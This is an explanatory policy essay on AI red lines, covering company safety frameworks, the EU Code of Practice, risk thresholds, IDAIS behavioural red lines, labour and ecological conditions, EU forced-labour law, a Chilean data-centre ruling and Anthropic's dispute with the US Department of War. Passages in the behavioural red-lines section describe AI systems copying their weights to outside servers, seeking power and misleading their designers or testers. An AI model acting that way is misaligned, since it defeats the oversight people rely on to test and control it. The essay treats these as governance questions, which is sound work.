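Google and Anthropic both allow a developer to take account of other companies' models. Google may judge its safeguards acceptable partly because a rival's public model is similarly capable and less well protected. This reasoning has some merit, because withholding a model prevents little harm if attackers can get an equivalent elsewhere. But every developer can make the same argument about the others, so the standard could fall without any company deciding to lower it. In response, Anthropic promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, and requires its board and an oversight trust to approve any decision to go ahead in which the comparison with rivals played a major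 part.

### The acceptance rule in the EU's Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, uses a similar structure in a regulatory setting. Signing is voluntary, but providers of models with systemic risk can use the Code to show that they comply with the AI Act, which binds them whether or not they sign. The Code's safety and security chapter lists four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

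For each risk, a signatory normally defines measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one the model has not reached. It must explain why staying within these tiers keeps the risk acceptable, and add a safety margin for later gains in capability, tests that did not reveal everything the model can do, and users who get round the safeguards.

The signatory may go ahead with development, release or use only if it finds the risks acceptable. If they are not, or if it can foresee that they soon won't be, it has to act before proceeding. Depending on what is necessary, it may have to:

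- hold the model back, restrict access to it, or withdraw or recall it;
- add safety or security measures;
- assess the risks again and make a fresh decision.

This is a fairly complete breach-triggered redline. Its consequences also apply to a model already on the market, whereas the OpenAI and Google rules above focus on the decision to release. But the provider still sets its own tiers. The Code also directs signatories to model risks with "state of the art" methods. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* points out that the Code never defines these methods, and experts do not agree on what they are.

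Companies have started to fit their existing policies to the new law. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies one process to both "systemic" risks under EU law and "catastrophic" risks under California's frontier AI law. California sets the threshold for harm at roughly more than 50 deaths or over a billion dollars in damage from a single event, but does not specify how likely that harm must be before a developer must act.

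### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. Unlike a capability threshold alone, it specifies how much harm its author is willing to accept. Other industries have used such limits for decades. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of American aviation, where the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. For British nuclear plants, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

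The simplest measure of risk is probability times severity. A 1% chance of 10 deaths and a 0.001% chance of 10,000 deaths both come to 0.1 expected deaths. A regulator who weighs catastrophes more heavily than this measure does can set a separate, stricter limit for the second risk.

A capability threshold can be derived from a risk threshold. Suppose a regulator decides that a model may add at most 2 expected deaths a year from attacks with known pathogens. The following figures are all invented:

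- D, the deaths in a successful attack, is 1,000.
- n, the number of groups a year that try and would use the model, is 2.
- r, the chance that a group which completes the laboratory work also succeeds at everything else, is 1%.
- u is the amount by which the model raises a group's chance of completing the laboratory work.
- s is the share of that help which the safeguards block.

The model then adds D × n × r × u × (1 − s) expected deaths a year, which is 20 × u × (1 − s). To keep this at 2 or below, u × (1 − s) must be no more than 0.1. Without safeguards, the model may raise a novice's chance of completing the work by at most 10 percentage points. Safeguards that block 80% of the help would allow a rise of up to 50 points.

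The developer should act before a test shows ten points, because the next test may be months away. Suppose it tests every six months, the help models give has been doubling in that time, and its testers typically get only two-thirds of the help a determined user could. It should then act at 10 ÷ (2 × 1.5), or about 3.3 points. Testing every three months would lower the growth factor from 2 to about 1.4 and raise the level for action to 4.7 points.

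Google's "alert thresholds" are meant to flag that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. Google may move them or test more often if progress speeds up. An early version of Anthropic's policy required tests to leave a margin for a sixfold increase in scale. According to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026), the company reported in October 2024 that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish that margin and that its methods could not predict it with confidence. It also lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, to avoid rushed work. Careful testing reduces one factor in the example, but the longer interval increases the other.

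The example also shows how fragile such a derivation is. If 20 groups a year try instead of two, the permitted rise falls from ten points to one. Even a rise of 3.3 points is hard to detect, because a trial with 100 novices in each arm, of whom about 5% succeed unaided, has a standard error of roughly 3.5 points. The formula also treats the five quantities as independent, although any of the ten pairs might be related. For example, a model that helps with laboratory work may also help a group to avoid the police. Most current risk models make the same assumption, which *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* finds is rarely justified.

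Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies set risk thresholds first, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. Comparing estimated risk directly with a limit would be more principled, but a company under commercial pressure could produce a conveniently low estimate. Koessler and colleagues also regard regulators as the most legitimate bodies to decide how much risk is acceptable. A company that publishes only a capability threshold has still decided how much risk to accept, but has not disclosed that decision.

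The companies' own texts separate capability thresholds from risk thresholds less clearly. Google's critical level for weapons is nominally a capability threshold, but it is partly a risk threshold because it refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale". To tell whether a model has reached it, a tester has to estimate how many people would misuse the model and how much damage they would do.

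### Behavioural red lines

Because behavioural red lines apply to what a system does and not to what it can do, they need a different kind of evidence.

The council members writing for the World Economic Forum collected nine candidate red lines, including self-replication, breaking into computers, impersonating a human and defaming real people. They wanted a red line to be clear, obviously justified, valid everywhere, and demanding enough that a developer couldn't comply simply by filtering outputs. They say some of the nine fall short, because the effectiveness of weapons advice depends on what the user already knows, and defamation law varies between countries.

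The ban on self-replication looks like one of the best candidates because copying is a definite event that engineers can log. But AI agents now often start more copies of the same model to split a task. A literal ban on a system autonomously creating copies of itself might cover this routine practice as well as an agent that copies its weights to a stranger's server.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of scientists' meetings, avoided part of this problem by including an exception in its Beijing statement of March 2024, the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*. The statement's ban on self-copying and self-improvement does not apply where a system has "explicit human approval and assistance". The exception would allow the shared task if somebody had approved it, but it leaves unclear whether one approval can cover a thousand copies.

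The statement contains five red lines, which have different kinds of target:

| Red line | What no AI system should do or be able to do | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | Be able to copy or improve itself without human approval and help | Capability |
| Power seeking | Take actions that unduly increase its power and influence | Behaviour |
| Assisting weapon development | Substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction | Effect on users |
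| Cyberattacks | Be able to carry out seriously damaging attacks autonomously | Capability |
| Deception | Be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about the other four | Capability |

A model that could copy itself but never does would breach the IDAIS line but comply with the council members' version. A developer can test for the ability by asking the model to try in a closed environment, but showing that the model would never copy itself unasked requires evidence about situations nobody has tested. The line on deception protects this evidence, because testers could not rely on their findings about the other four lines if a system could consistently mislead them.

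Company frameworks tend to start with capability and bring in behaviour later. Anthropic expects to argue at first that AI systems with access to sensitive assets are safe because of what they cannot do. As that becomes harder to show, it expects to need evidence that the systems lack the propensity to deceive or sabotage, along with restrictions and monitoring. Google has a tracked level for models with enough stealth and awareness of their situation that it cannot rule out their undermining human control. Google may still find such a model acceptable if it judges the model very unlikely to have the propensity to do so.

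*Rethinking the Redlines Against AI Existential Risks*, by the Chinese researchers Zeng, Guan and colleagues, builds on the IDAIS list but finds its five red lines somewhat ad hoc, and calls for a theory to justify them and guide their revision. It treats a red line as an external safeguard that should still hold when a system's internal values fail. This is a useful test of any proposal. Training a model to refuse to copy itself would not pass, because the refusal disappears if the training fails, but a barrier that prevents the model from reaching its own weights might.

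Yang, Lu and colleagues at the Shanghai AI Laboratory argue in *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) that AI capability and safety should advance together, along a 45-degree line on a graph of the two. They place the five IDAIS red lines far below this line, where capability has outrun safety and the results could be catastrophic and irreversible. A "yellow line" comes before the red lines, as an early warning that a system's capabilities are approaching a dangerous level. Models would need only basic testing until they reach the yellow line, and more rigorous assurance once they pass it.

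The yellow line corresponds to the fourth of the six steps and resembles Google's alert thresholds. Yang and colleagues present it as an addition to policies such as Anthropic's. The graph is less helpful as a rule to apply, because a 45-degree line is meaningful only if safety and capability can be measured in comparable units, and nobody has such a scale.

### Banning the capability itself

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, drops the conditional form. In the earlier notation, its rule is C, whatever the safeguards. The bill, covered in Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, and would pause the development of advanced AI. Congress has not enacted it.

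The precursor traits serve as a safety margin. Nobody can establish that a system is superintelligent without first building it, so legislators who want to prevent superintelligence have to set the limit at something that comes earlier. The earlier the limit, the more systems it covers that are useful and fairly harmless, which is the objection in Reason's title. Google's framework requires a company that crosses an alert threshold to investigate and respond, whereas the bill would require a developer whose system showed a precursor trait to remove the trait or give up the system.

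The case for an absolute ban is strongest where nobody knows which safeguards would be enough. No S is then available, so a rule against "C and not S" has the same effect as a rule against C. Supporters of the bill can argue that this is now true of superintelligence. Opponents can reply that a conditional rule would also ban superintelligence for now, and would lift the ban automatically if sufficient safeguards were found. That reply depends on somebody trustworthy deciding when the safeguards are good enough. In November 2026 Casar gave priority to a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI.

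### The specification problem

The best evidence on what AI researchers think of such limits also concerns self-improvement. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven worked at frontier companies and four had done so before. Nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and non-profit organisations. The interviewers asked about red lines as triggers and sometimes raised the IDAIS line on self-copying and self-improvement as a possible treaty.

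Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but they were divided on red lines, and even supporters saw difficulties. Five clearly preferred transparency to fixed thresholds, often without being asked. The split should not be read as a poll, because Field and colleagues invited 182 people, found ten of the participants through recommendations and professional contacts, and used an AI model to sort the answers into categories. The interviews are more useful for the objections participants raised.

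Field and colleagues call one objection to such limits the specification problem. One forecasting researcher said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the underlying risk. A ban on "autonomous self-improvement" describes the worry well, but another participant pointed out that even a compiler, which turns code into a form that machines can run, optimises software. A regulator could instead set a more exact limit that anyone can check, such as forbidding any model that scores above 80% on a set of machine-learning tasks. But a developer might train a harmless model on those tasks and breach the limit, while a model that sped up research in some other way stayed below it.

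The February 2026 text of Anthropic's research threshold referred to compressing two years of progress into one, which readers could take to mean either doubling progress or doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic clarified in April that it meant progress. Even with the clearer wording, someone still has to judge what the pace would have been without AI.

One participant expected verification to be "a nightmare", and some thought enforcement would require authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance. Others worried that a limit could be set so early that it blocked useful work, or too late to be of any use. A researcher at a frontier company thought AI might pass a feared threshold without much consequence.

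The first of three reasonable replies to the specification problem is that law often begins with a general standard and narrows the grey zone by deciding cases. A regulator could rule that an agent may start approved copies for a task but may not copy its weights to an outside server, then decide harder cases as they arise. This approach suits self-replication, where people can learn from small incidents before a large one happens. It suits biological weapons much less well, because waiting for enough attacks to build up a body of rulings would be unacceptable. Regulators would have to use near misses and test results instead.

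The second is to choose a conservative level and accept some false alarms. Raman and colleagues argue for "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety when data are scarce. The harm from a false alarm depends heavily on what the rule requires once the level is crossed. More testing and better security would take a developer's time and money, while a permanent ban could mean losing a valuable technology. A drafter can therefore set a lower level in a conditional rule than in an absolute one.

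The third is to put the burden of proof on developers. IDAIS wants them to "convincingly demonstrate" that their systems will not cross the lines, through rigorous testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proof. A regulator then needs only a rough line for deciding who must produce evidence, and the exact level can be settled when that evidence is debated. A developer can also choose to treat an uncertain case as if the line had been crossed. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its Astra model, a lower bar than showing that the model had them.

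Shifting the burden of proof to developers makes the standard of proof vague instead of the threshold. Anthropic's recommendations rely on strong arguments because the company does not think it can specify the right tests in advance, and it admits that developers may differ widely over what counts as a good assessment. It concludes that third parties should ideally decide which developers must make such arguments and whether the arguments are adequate. For now, under Anthropic's own policy, its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make that judgement.

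## Conditions on labour, ecology and markets

A developer could meet every capability limit described so far and still rely on badly paid annotators and a data centre that drains a depleted aquifer. A roundtable in New Delhi on 18 February 2026, held alongside the India AI Impact Summit, produced one of the fullest attempts to write conditions on AI's use of labour and natural resources. The Global Digital Justice Forum, a network that includes IT for Change, convened it with the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Centre for Communication Governance at National Law University Delhi, the University of Edinburgh's Planetary AI Network and The Future Society. More than 40 researchers, campaigners and policy specialists took part, and Shobhit S. and Sanjay wrote up the results for IT for Change in April.

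Shobhit S. and Sanjay argue that rules built around use cases neglect mines and annotation firms, and that a list of forbidden applications also leaves control of chips, data and cloud services untouched. They regard AI as infrastructure and as a way of organising production, so whoever controls those resources also shapes how other people work. In their account, the EU AI Act protects some workers who are subject to AI, such as job applicants facing biased hiring software, but does not systematically protect those who produce it. They add that proposals to bring labour and mineral extraction into AI governance, made during South Africa's G20 presidency, were diluted after advanced economies objected.

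The participants divided into groups by topic, and each group paired baselines with redlines. The groups produced 29 redlines: five on markets, nine on labour, eight on ecology and seven on democracy.

### Three baselines and their redlines

Three of the pairs show how the scheme would work. Shobhit S. and Sanjay do not list measurements, so the second row gives what an inspector would need to know.

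| | Labour disclosure | Ecological thresholds | Traumatic content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Companies trace and disclose subcontracting and working conditions along the whole chain | Approval depends on how much energy, water, land and material a system or site uses | Workers have exposure limits, monitoring, psychological care and a right to refuse harmful tasks without losing their livelihood |
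| What someone must measure | Whether a disclosure exists for this system, and whether it is true | Use of each resource, compared with a set limit | Hours of exposure, access to care, and what happens to workers who refuse |
| Who measures | The company; no named verifier | The company, with independent auditors; no named body to set the limit | No named inspector |
| What a breach blocks | Deployment of the system | The system or the infrastructure | The system |

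Read literally, the disclosure redline does not require good working conditions. A developer that truthfully reported paying its annotators a dollar an hour could deploy its model. A separate redline partly addresses this by forbidding systems that depend on offshore labour unless they meet minimum labour standards and share value fairly. The disclosures would provide the evidence for enforcing it.

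The most demanding part of the disclosure redline is its requirement for a "system-level" account. The developer would have to link a particular model to particular batches of work, not just publish a company-wide report on suppliers. But the same labelled dataset may go into several models and may have passed through layers of subcontractors and crowdworking platforms.

Ecological thresholds are easier to apply to infrastructure than to models. A regulator can compare a data centre's metered water use with what the local basin can sustain. But one site may train a model, run several others and host email, and Shobhit S. and Sanjay acknowledge that no one can use companies' current disclosures to attribute energy or water use to a particular system.

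They want absolute limits based on local conditions instead of the current reliance on efficiency gains. A data centre that halves its water use per computation but triples its computing still uses 50% more water. A limit for each site would not be enough, because ten data centres could all comply and together exhaust the aquifer beneath them. The regulator would also need a limit for the aquifer.

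Like a capability threshold with duties, the redline on traumatic content allows the work only if enforceable safeguards are in place. However, it applies to systems "dependent on" such work, and it is unclear whether a safety filter still depends on the moderators who labelled violent images for it three years ago. The right to refuse is also hard to check. If nobody at a firm has ever refused a task, the workers may be content or they may be afraid of losing their jobs. Shobhit S. and Sanjay report that employers use non-disclosure clauses and informal pressure to stop workers from organising. Both would also hinder an inspector's interviews.

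### Markets and democracy

Most of the market redlines do not concern a particular AI system. The most workable one forbids specific conduct, including exclusive deals, bundling, and buying start-ups to eliminate future rivals. A competition authority could investigate Nvidia's bundling of its chips with its CUDA software, or an arrangement like the one that made Microsoft OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. Shobhit S. and Sanjay cite both as examples. Another redline forbids "market structures" that entrench the concentration of capital and technology in a few firms. No single firm necessarily breaches that rule, and there may be no product to withhold. An authority could block a merger or break up a company, but the redline doesn't specify either remedy.

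The democracy list includes ordinary use bans on mass surveillance, predictive policing, autonomous weapons, and deepfakes designed to mislead voters. Shobhit S. and Sanjay would therefore keep use bans, but they object to a system of governance that contains little else. Their own bans would need the same careful drafting as Article 5. For example, their ban on repurposing civilian AI systems for military use could prevent an army from using ordinary translation software.

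### Laws on forced labour and conflict minerals

The EU's ban on products made with forced labour is the closest existing law to the labour redlines. *Regulation (EU) 2024/3015* (2024), which applies from 14 December 2027, prohibits selling such products in the EU or exporting them from it. The regulation uses the International Labour Organization (ILO) definition of forced labour, which is work that is demanded under threat of a penalty and that the worker has not offered to do voluntarily.

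Forced labour at any stage of production is enough for a breach, even if it affects only one component. According to Jones Day's *EU Forced Labor Guidelines* (2026), the EU law covers companies of every size, and the European Commission's guidelines treat compliance as an obligation of result. A company can therefore be in breach even if it checked its suppliers carefully.

Forced labour leaves no trace on the finished product, so customs officers cannot find it by opening a container. The regulation relies on investigators instead:

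1. The authority asks the company what it has done about the risk of forced labour, and the company has 30 working days to reply. The Commission handles cases outside the EU and national authorities handle those inside it.
2. Within another 30 working days, the authority decides whether it has objective and verifiable grounds for suspicion.
3. If it does, it opens an investigation and tries to reach a decision within nine months.
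4. If it finds a breach, it bans the product and orders the company to withdraw it from sale and dispose of it. Where the problem lies in a replaceable part, the company can replace that part.
5. The authority lifts the ban once the company shows that it has eliminated forced labour from the product's supply chain.

The authority normally has to establish the breach, whereas the disclosure redline would keep a system off the market until its developer produced evidence. This difference matters most outside the EU, where the Commission can inspect a site only if the companies concerned consent and the government does not object. But if a company or a public authority obstructs the investigation, the Commission may decide based on any other facts available.

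The regulation would apply more readily to AI hardware than to data work. A server is a product, and it breaches the ban if forced labourers mined the metal in it. A model that customers use over the internet looks more like a service, and Slaughter and May's *European Commission publishes guidelines for the Forced Labour Regulation* explains that the Commission's guidelines exclude services. A robot sold with a model inside it would be a harder case, because the ban covers forced labour in any work or processing related to a product.

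Much of the mistreatment that Shobhit S. and Sanjay describe would also not count as forced labour. Low pay and distressing material do not meet the definition by themselves, although the ILO's warning signs include withheld wages and the abuse of a worker's vulnerability. In July, Van Bael & Bellis' *European Commission publishes Forced Labour Single Portal and guidelines* (2026) noted that the Commission had not yet published its database of high-risk regions and products, due on 14 June, or opened its channel for complaints.

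The EU's 2017 conflict-minerals regulation is weaker. It covers tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold, which manufacturers use in electronics, and requires importers to check their supply chains following OECD guidance. An importer breaches it by failing to make these checks, but the regulation does not forbid the sale of ore merely because an armed group profited from it. The labour disclosure redline would combine features of both laws by requiring evidence about the supply chain and keeping the system out of use if that evidence was missing.

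### The Cerrillos data centre

Environmental permits are the nearest equivalent to the ecological redlines, because officials decide whether to grant them before construction begins. In February 2020 Chilean officials approved a $200 million Google data centre in Cerrillos, a district of Santiago. Google planned to cool the servers with groundwater from three wells, and Semafor's *Chile Google data center gets permit partially revoked* puts the expected consumption at 7.6 million litres a day.

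The wells drew on the Santiago Central aquifer, where Chile already had something like an ecological threshold. The national water authority had restricted new extraction in 2005, and in November 2019 it stopped granting new rights because demand exceeded supply. These restrictions did not stop the project, because Google's local company held water rights that predated them, which the authority let it transfer to the new site.

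According to the judgment of the environmental court (Segundo Tribunal Ambiental, 2024), Google had used a shorter assessment procedure open only to projects without significant adverse effects. On 31 January 2020 the water authority objected that Google's model omitted the direct recharge of the aquifer. The authority could not rule out that the predicted 60-centimetre fall in water levels was a significant effect.

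On 4 February the environmental assessment service asked the water authority for clarification, and three days later the authority replied that there would be no effects. Its records since 2007 showed no payments of the fee that Chile charges for unused water rights, so it presumed that the previous users had been pumping the water all along and that the data centre would change nothing. In the same reply, the authority conceded that Google's information was deficient and that confirming the presumption would require field data. Officials approved the project on 24 February.

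The municipality and 14 residents challenged the permit, according to Climate Case Chart's *Municipality of Cerrillos Google Data Center v. Evaluation Commission*. The municipality and 13 of the residents withdrew after Google said it would cool the servers with air. Google's company argued that the complaint about water was now moot, but the court continued the case with the one remaining claimant because the new plan had not changed the original permit.

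On 26 February 2024 the court annulled the permit in part. The judges accepted that no law or regulation required the assessment to consider climate change, but they relied on the preventive and precautionary principles. They held that because the aquifer was so vulnerable, officials should have assessed it under the worst plausible conditions, which included the effects of climate change in a country that had suffered more than a decade of drought. The water authority had required monthly monitoring of the wells, but the court held that this could not replace a proper assessment. It ordered officials to reopen the assessment and barred Google from carrying out the project until they issued a new decision.

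That September, Google announced that it would rework the project from scratch (Reuters, *Google takes Chile data center plans back to square one*, 2024). Chile has since changed its rules. *Cambio climático y evaluación ambiental* (Fuentes Berríos and Parker Tagle, 2025) traces how regulatory reforms and technical guides brought climate change into environmental assessment.

The court set no limit in litres. It annulled the permit because Google and the officials had not shown that the effect on the aquifer would be insignificant. The case therefore supports the redline against projects without an ecological impact assessment more directly than the one on thresholds. (Shobhit S. and Sanjay cite it as a dispute over Indigenous land, but the ruling turned on groundwater.)

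The ruling also depended on a specific site, an official decision that a resident could challenge, and a court with the power to annul that decision. Few countries have an equivalent procedure for releasing an AI model. Even with these advantages, the case took more than three years, and the court declined to suspend the permit during that time. The result blocked a building but did not affect any AI system.

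Residents on the northern outskirts of Santiago were less successful against Amazon. They argued that the permit for its data centre ignored a high-voltage line the site would need, but they lost and the project is going ahead, according to Reuters' *Amazon's Chile data center moves ahead after residents lose environmental challenge* (2026). The lifecycle assessment that Shobhit S. and Sanjay propose would presumably include such a line. It would also need to cover water and electricity together, because replacing water cooling with air cooling often increases electricity use.

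### Missing numbers, repeated baselines and who bears the cost

None of the 29 redlines includes a number. This is a serious gap where the rule depends on a quantity, as with ecological thresholds and "large-scale" job losses. It matters less for the others. The Forced Labour Regulation has no numerical threshold because any forced labour breaches it, and the Chilean court did not need one either. Shobhit S. and Sanjay can also reply that no roundtable could choose a water limit that suited both Santiago and Dublin. But someone still has to choose the local limit. Shobhit S. and Sanjay themselves describe governments so keen to attract data centres that they neglect ecology in their planning, and such a government could set a limit so high that no project would exceed it.

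Some redlines repeat their baselines. One baseline gives workers protection "regardless of contractual status", and its redline forbids firms from denying protection because of that status. Another redline is weaker than its baseline. The baseline makes lead firms and subcontractors jointly liable for labour violations, but the redline only forbids lead firms from shifting "all" responsibility, so a firm might comply by keeping a token share. A separate redline is useful if it adds a consequence, as the disclosure rule does by blocking deployment.

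The conditions could also harm the people they are supposed to help. A company can respond to a labour condition by improving its supplier's practices or by switching suppliers. Shobhit S. and Sanjay report that Meta moved content moderation from Kenya to Ghana after litigation and public exposure of working conditions there, and kept similar practices. The move took work away from Kenya without making the work safer.

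Supply-chain law offers a partial answer by enforcing the condition where the product is sold. The Forced Labour Regulation applies wherever a product comes from, so a company would gain nothing by moving the same abuse to another country. The company might still abandon every country that looked risky. The European Union recognised this problem and told authorities to consider the consequences for workers and, where appropriate, to help companies end forced labour.

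The rules for lifting a ban give workers less protection. A company normally has to remove forced labour from its supply chain, which it could apparently do by changing supplier. It must end the specific abuse that investigators found only if the authority has withheld the product instead of ordering its disposal. Withholding is an option mainly for strategic or critical supply chains. Where a state imposes the forced labour, the Commission's guidelines accept that leaving may be the company's only option, as Slaughter and May note.

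Shobhit S. and Sanjay propose other protections, including joint liability for lead firms, the right to refuse harmful tasks, and trade and tax reforms that would share AI's value with the countries supplying the labour. Joint liability would discourage lead firms from using subcontractors to avoid responsibility. The right to refuse would help workers who still have a job, but not those whose employer has lost its contract. The trade and tax reforms would need the agreement of rich countries, including some that resisted the G20 proposals.

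A country that adopted the disclosure redline alone could also lose access to useful systems. Labour chains are now so opaque that many models would probably fail the test, and a clinic in Nairobi might have to give up a diagnostic tool because a developer in California had kept no labour records. Kenya has much less influence over that developer than the EU does. Google could also absorb the cost of tracing labour more easily than a Kenyan start-up could, so the redline conflicts with the roundtable's aim of supporting smaller firms.

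The EU's Forced Labour Regulation reduces the burden on small companies without exempting them. Authorities must consider a company's size when they choose whom to investigate and when they set deadlines. The regulation also gives companies three years to prepare between its adoption and its application. A similar delay would give AI developers time to document the labour behind new models, but it would not help with older ones. The regulation will cover goods made before it applies if they are still on sale. If legislators took the same approach to labour disclosure, they would have to withdraw every model whose developer could not reconstruct the records, or exempt the models already in use.

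## Who must obey along the value chain

A labour condition can deprive a company of a model even if the company never hired an annotator, while a ban on a use places no duty on the annotator's employer. The call centre's emotion software, for example, might have come about as follows. Workers in Nairobi listen to recorded calls and label the voices angry or calm. A developer in California buys the labels and trains a general-purpose model that can interpret speech. A software company in Lyon builds a product on the model and sells it to a call centre in Dublin, which uses it to report its agents' moods to their managers.

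| Actor | Ban on inferring emotions at work | Condition on capability | Labour disclosure redline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling firm | Does not apply, because labelling is neither supply nor use of the system | Does not apply | Applies indirectly, because its customers need its records |
| Model developer | Applies if it also supplies a system that customers are likely to use this way | Applies | Applies, and the developer has to collect the records |
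| Software company | Applies | Usually does not apply | Applies, but the company depends on the developer's records |
| Call centre | Applies | Does not apply | Applies, but the call centre depends on both suppliers |

### Model providers, system providers and deployers

Under the AI Act, a model is the trained component, and a system adds what people need to use it, such as an interface. The California company is therefore a model provider, the Lyon company a system provider and the call centre a deployer. One company can hold several roles. For example, a developer that also runs its own chat assistant provides both a model and a system.

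A model provider must keep technical documentation, give companies that build on the model the information they need, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of the largest models also have the systemic-risk duties described earlier. None of these duties requires the California company to find out how a Dublin call centre uses its model.

The European Commission's guidelines on banned practices partly fill this gap. As the Future of Privacy Forum points out, they extend the bans to general-purpose systems, which Article 5 does not mention, but they refer only to systems, not models. A provider should not release a system that is "reasonably likely" to behave, or be used, in a prohibited way. The Commission expects such providers to build in safeguards, exclude banned practices in their terms of use and tell customers how to use the system properly.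 It assigns more responsibility to those better placed to prevent the harm.

This works well if the California company sells a voice assistant with a ready-made "staff mood" report, but less well if it sells only access to the model, because the Lyon company then made the system and chose what it reports.

The exemption for purely personal use does not cover suppliers, so a company that sells facial recognition for home use must still comply with the Act.

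Article 25 of the Act moves duties from one company to another. It concerns high-risk systems, a category that includes software for inferring customers' emotions. A company becomes the provider of such a system, with all the provider's duties, if it does any of these things:

- puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market;
- substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk;
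- changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

Suppose the Dublin call centre had bought an ordinary voice assistant and set it up to detect angry customers. Under the third rule, the call centre would become the provider. Once the postponed high-risk duties apply, it would need a risk management system, technical documentation and a conformity assessment. The original provider would no longer be responsible for that particular system, but would have to supply information and technical help unless it had clearly stated in advance that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system.

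Article 25 does not shift the bans in this way. If the call centre uses the same assistant on its own agents, it is in breach as a user, and no paperwork can make the use lawful. Whether the assistant's supplier is also in breach depends on how likely that use was.

### Checks on suppliers and customers

None of these roles describes the labelling firm. The OECD's *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, which advises businesses on finding and addressing harm connected with their work, covers more of the chain. It applies to suppliers of AI inputs (Group 1), enterprises in the AI system lifecycle (Group 2), and businesses that use AI.

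The checks apply both up and down the value chain. A Group 1 supplier should find out which of its customers develop AI and what kinds of system they are building, so a firm selling labelled voice data would ask what the labels are for. A Group 2 company should keep a register of its systems and look for risks in both its inputs and its products. The OECD's examples include labour risks in data annotation, for inputs, and emotion recognition technology, for products. A company with too many systems to examine closely can start with a questionnaire and investigate further where the answers suggest high risk.

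The OECD also asks companies to consider whether their own purchasing makes it harder for suppliers to behave well. A developer that wants a million data labels within days at the lowest price may be causing the conditions its code of conduct forbids. This guidance is not binding, so a company that ignores it can go on selling its product.

Shobhit S. and Sanjay propose joint liability for lead firms, which would give the developer a stronger reason to ask about a contractor's wages before signing the contract. Suppose a labelling firm owes 200 workers $500 each and closes down with no assets. Ordinarily the workers could claim the $100,000 only from the labelling firm. Under joint liability they could claim the full amount from the developer, which could then try to recover it from the labelling firm. The developer would therefore bear the risk that its contractor is insolvent.

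Identifying the lead firm is the hard part. A developer that commissions labels and sets the deadlines is an obvious candidate. But if a data broker commissioned the labels and sold copies to three developers, none of the developers controlled the work. Legislators could make each developer liable in proportion to what it paid, which is fairer to the developers, or let workers recover the full amount from any one of them, which saves workers from filing three lawsuits. Unlike a redline, joint liability compensates the workers and leaves the model on sale.

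### Use bans written into contracts

Much of the restriction on how people use a model comes from private contracts. A developer publishes a usage policy, and customers accept it as a condition of access. The Lyon company then has to put similar terms in its contract with the call centre, because otherwise the call centre could do things the company has promised to prevent. Contracts can therefore extend a ban to countries with no AI law.

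The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes three layers of protection on the commercial version of Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, runs safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene, and, through its usage policy, has customers agree not to use Claude for certain purposes.

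A developer that finds a breach can suspend the customer's account in minutes, without a hearing. But if the California developer suspends the Lyon company because of what happened in Dublin, the Lyon company's other clients lose the product too, even if they did nothing wrong. The threat of suspension gives the Lyon company a good reason to supervise its clients.

Contracts also give outsiders weak protection. The agents whose voices the software analyses are not parties to the usage policy and generally can't enforce it. The developer can change the policy or grant exceptions, and it may hesitate to suspend a large customer.

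### Anthropic and the US Department of War

In 2026 the US Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, refused such terms from Anthropic. A court order from Judge Rita Lin in California sets out the background, most of which neither side disputed. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Department used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Claude Gov's usage policy permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. With those limits in place, the Department gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

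In autumn 2025 the Department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. The main events that followed were:

- **9 January 2026:** Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.
- **24 February:** Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise the Department would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.
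- **26 February:** Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly refused.
- **27 February:** President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company.
- **3 March:** Hegseth signed the formal designation. The next day one of the Department's under secretaries, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing contract language.
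- **9 March:** Anthropic sued in California and in the federal appeals court in Washington, because the Department had relied on two statutes that send challenges to different courts.

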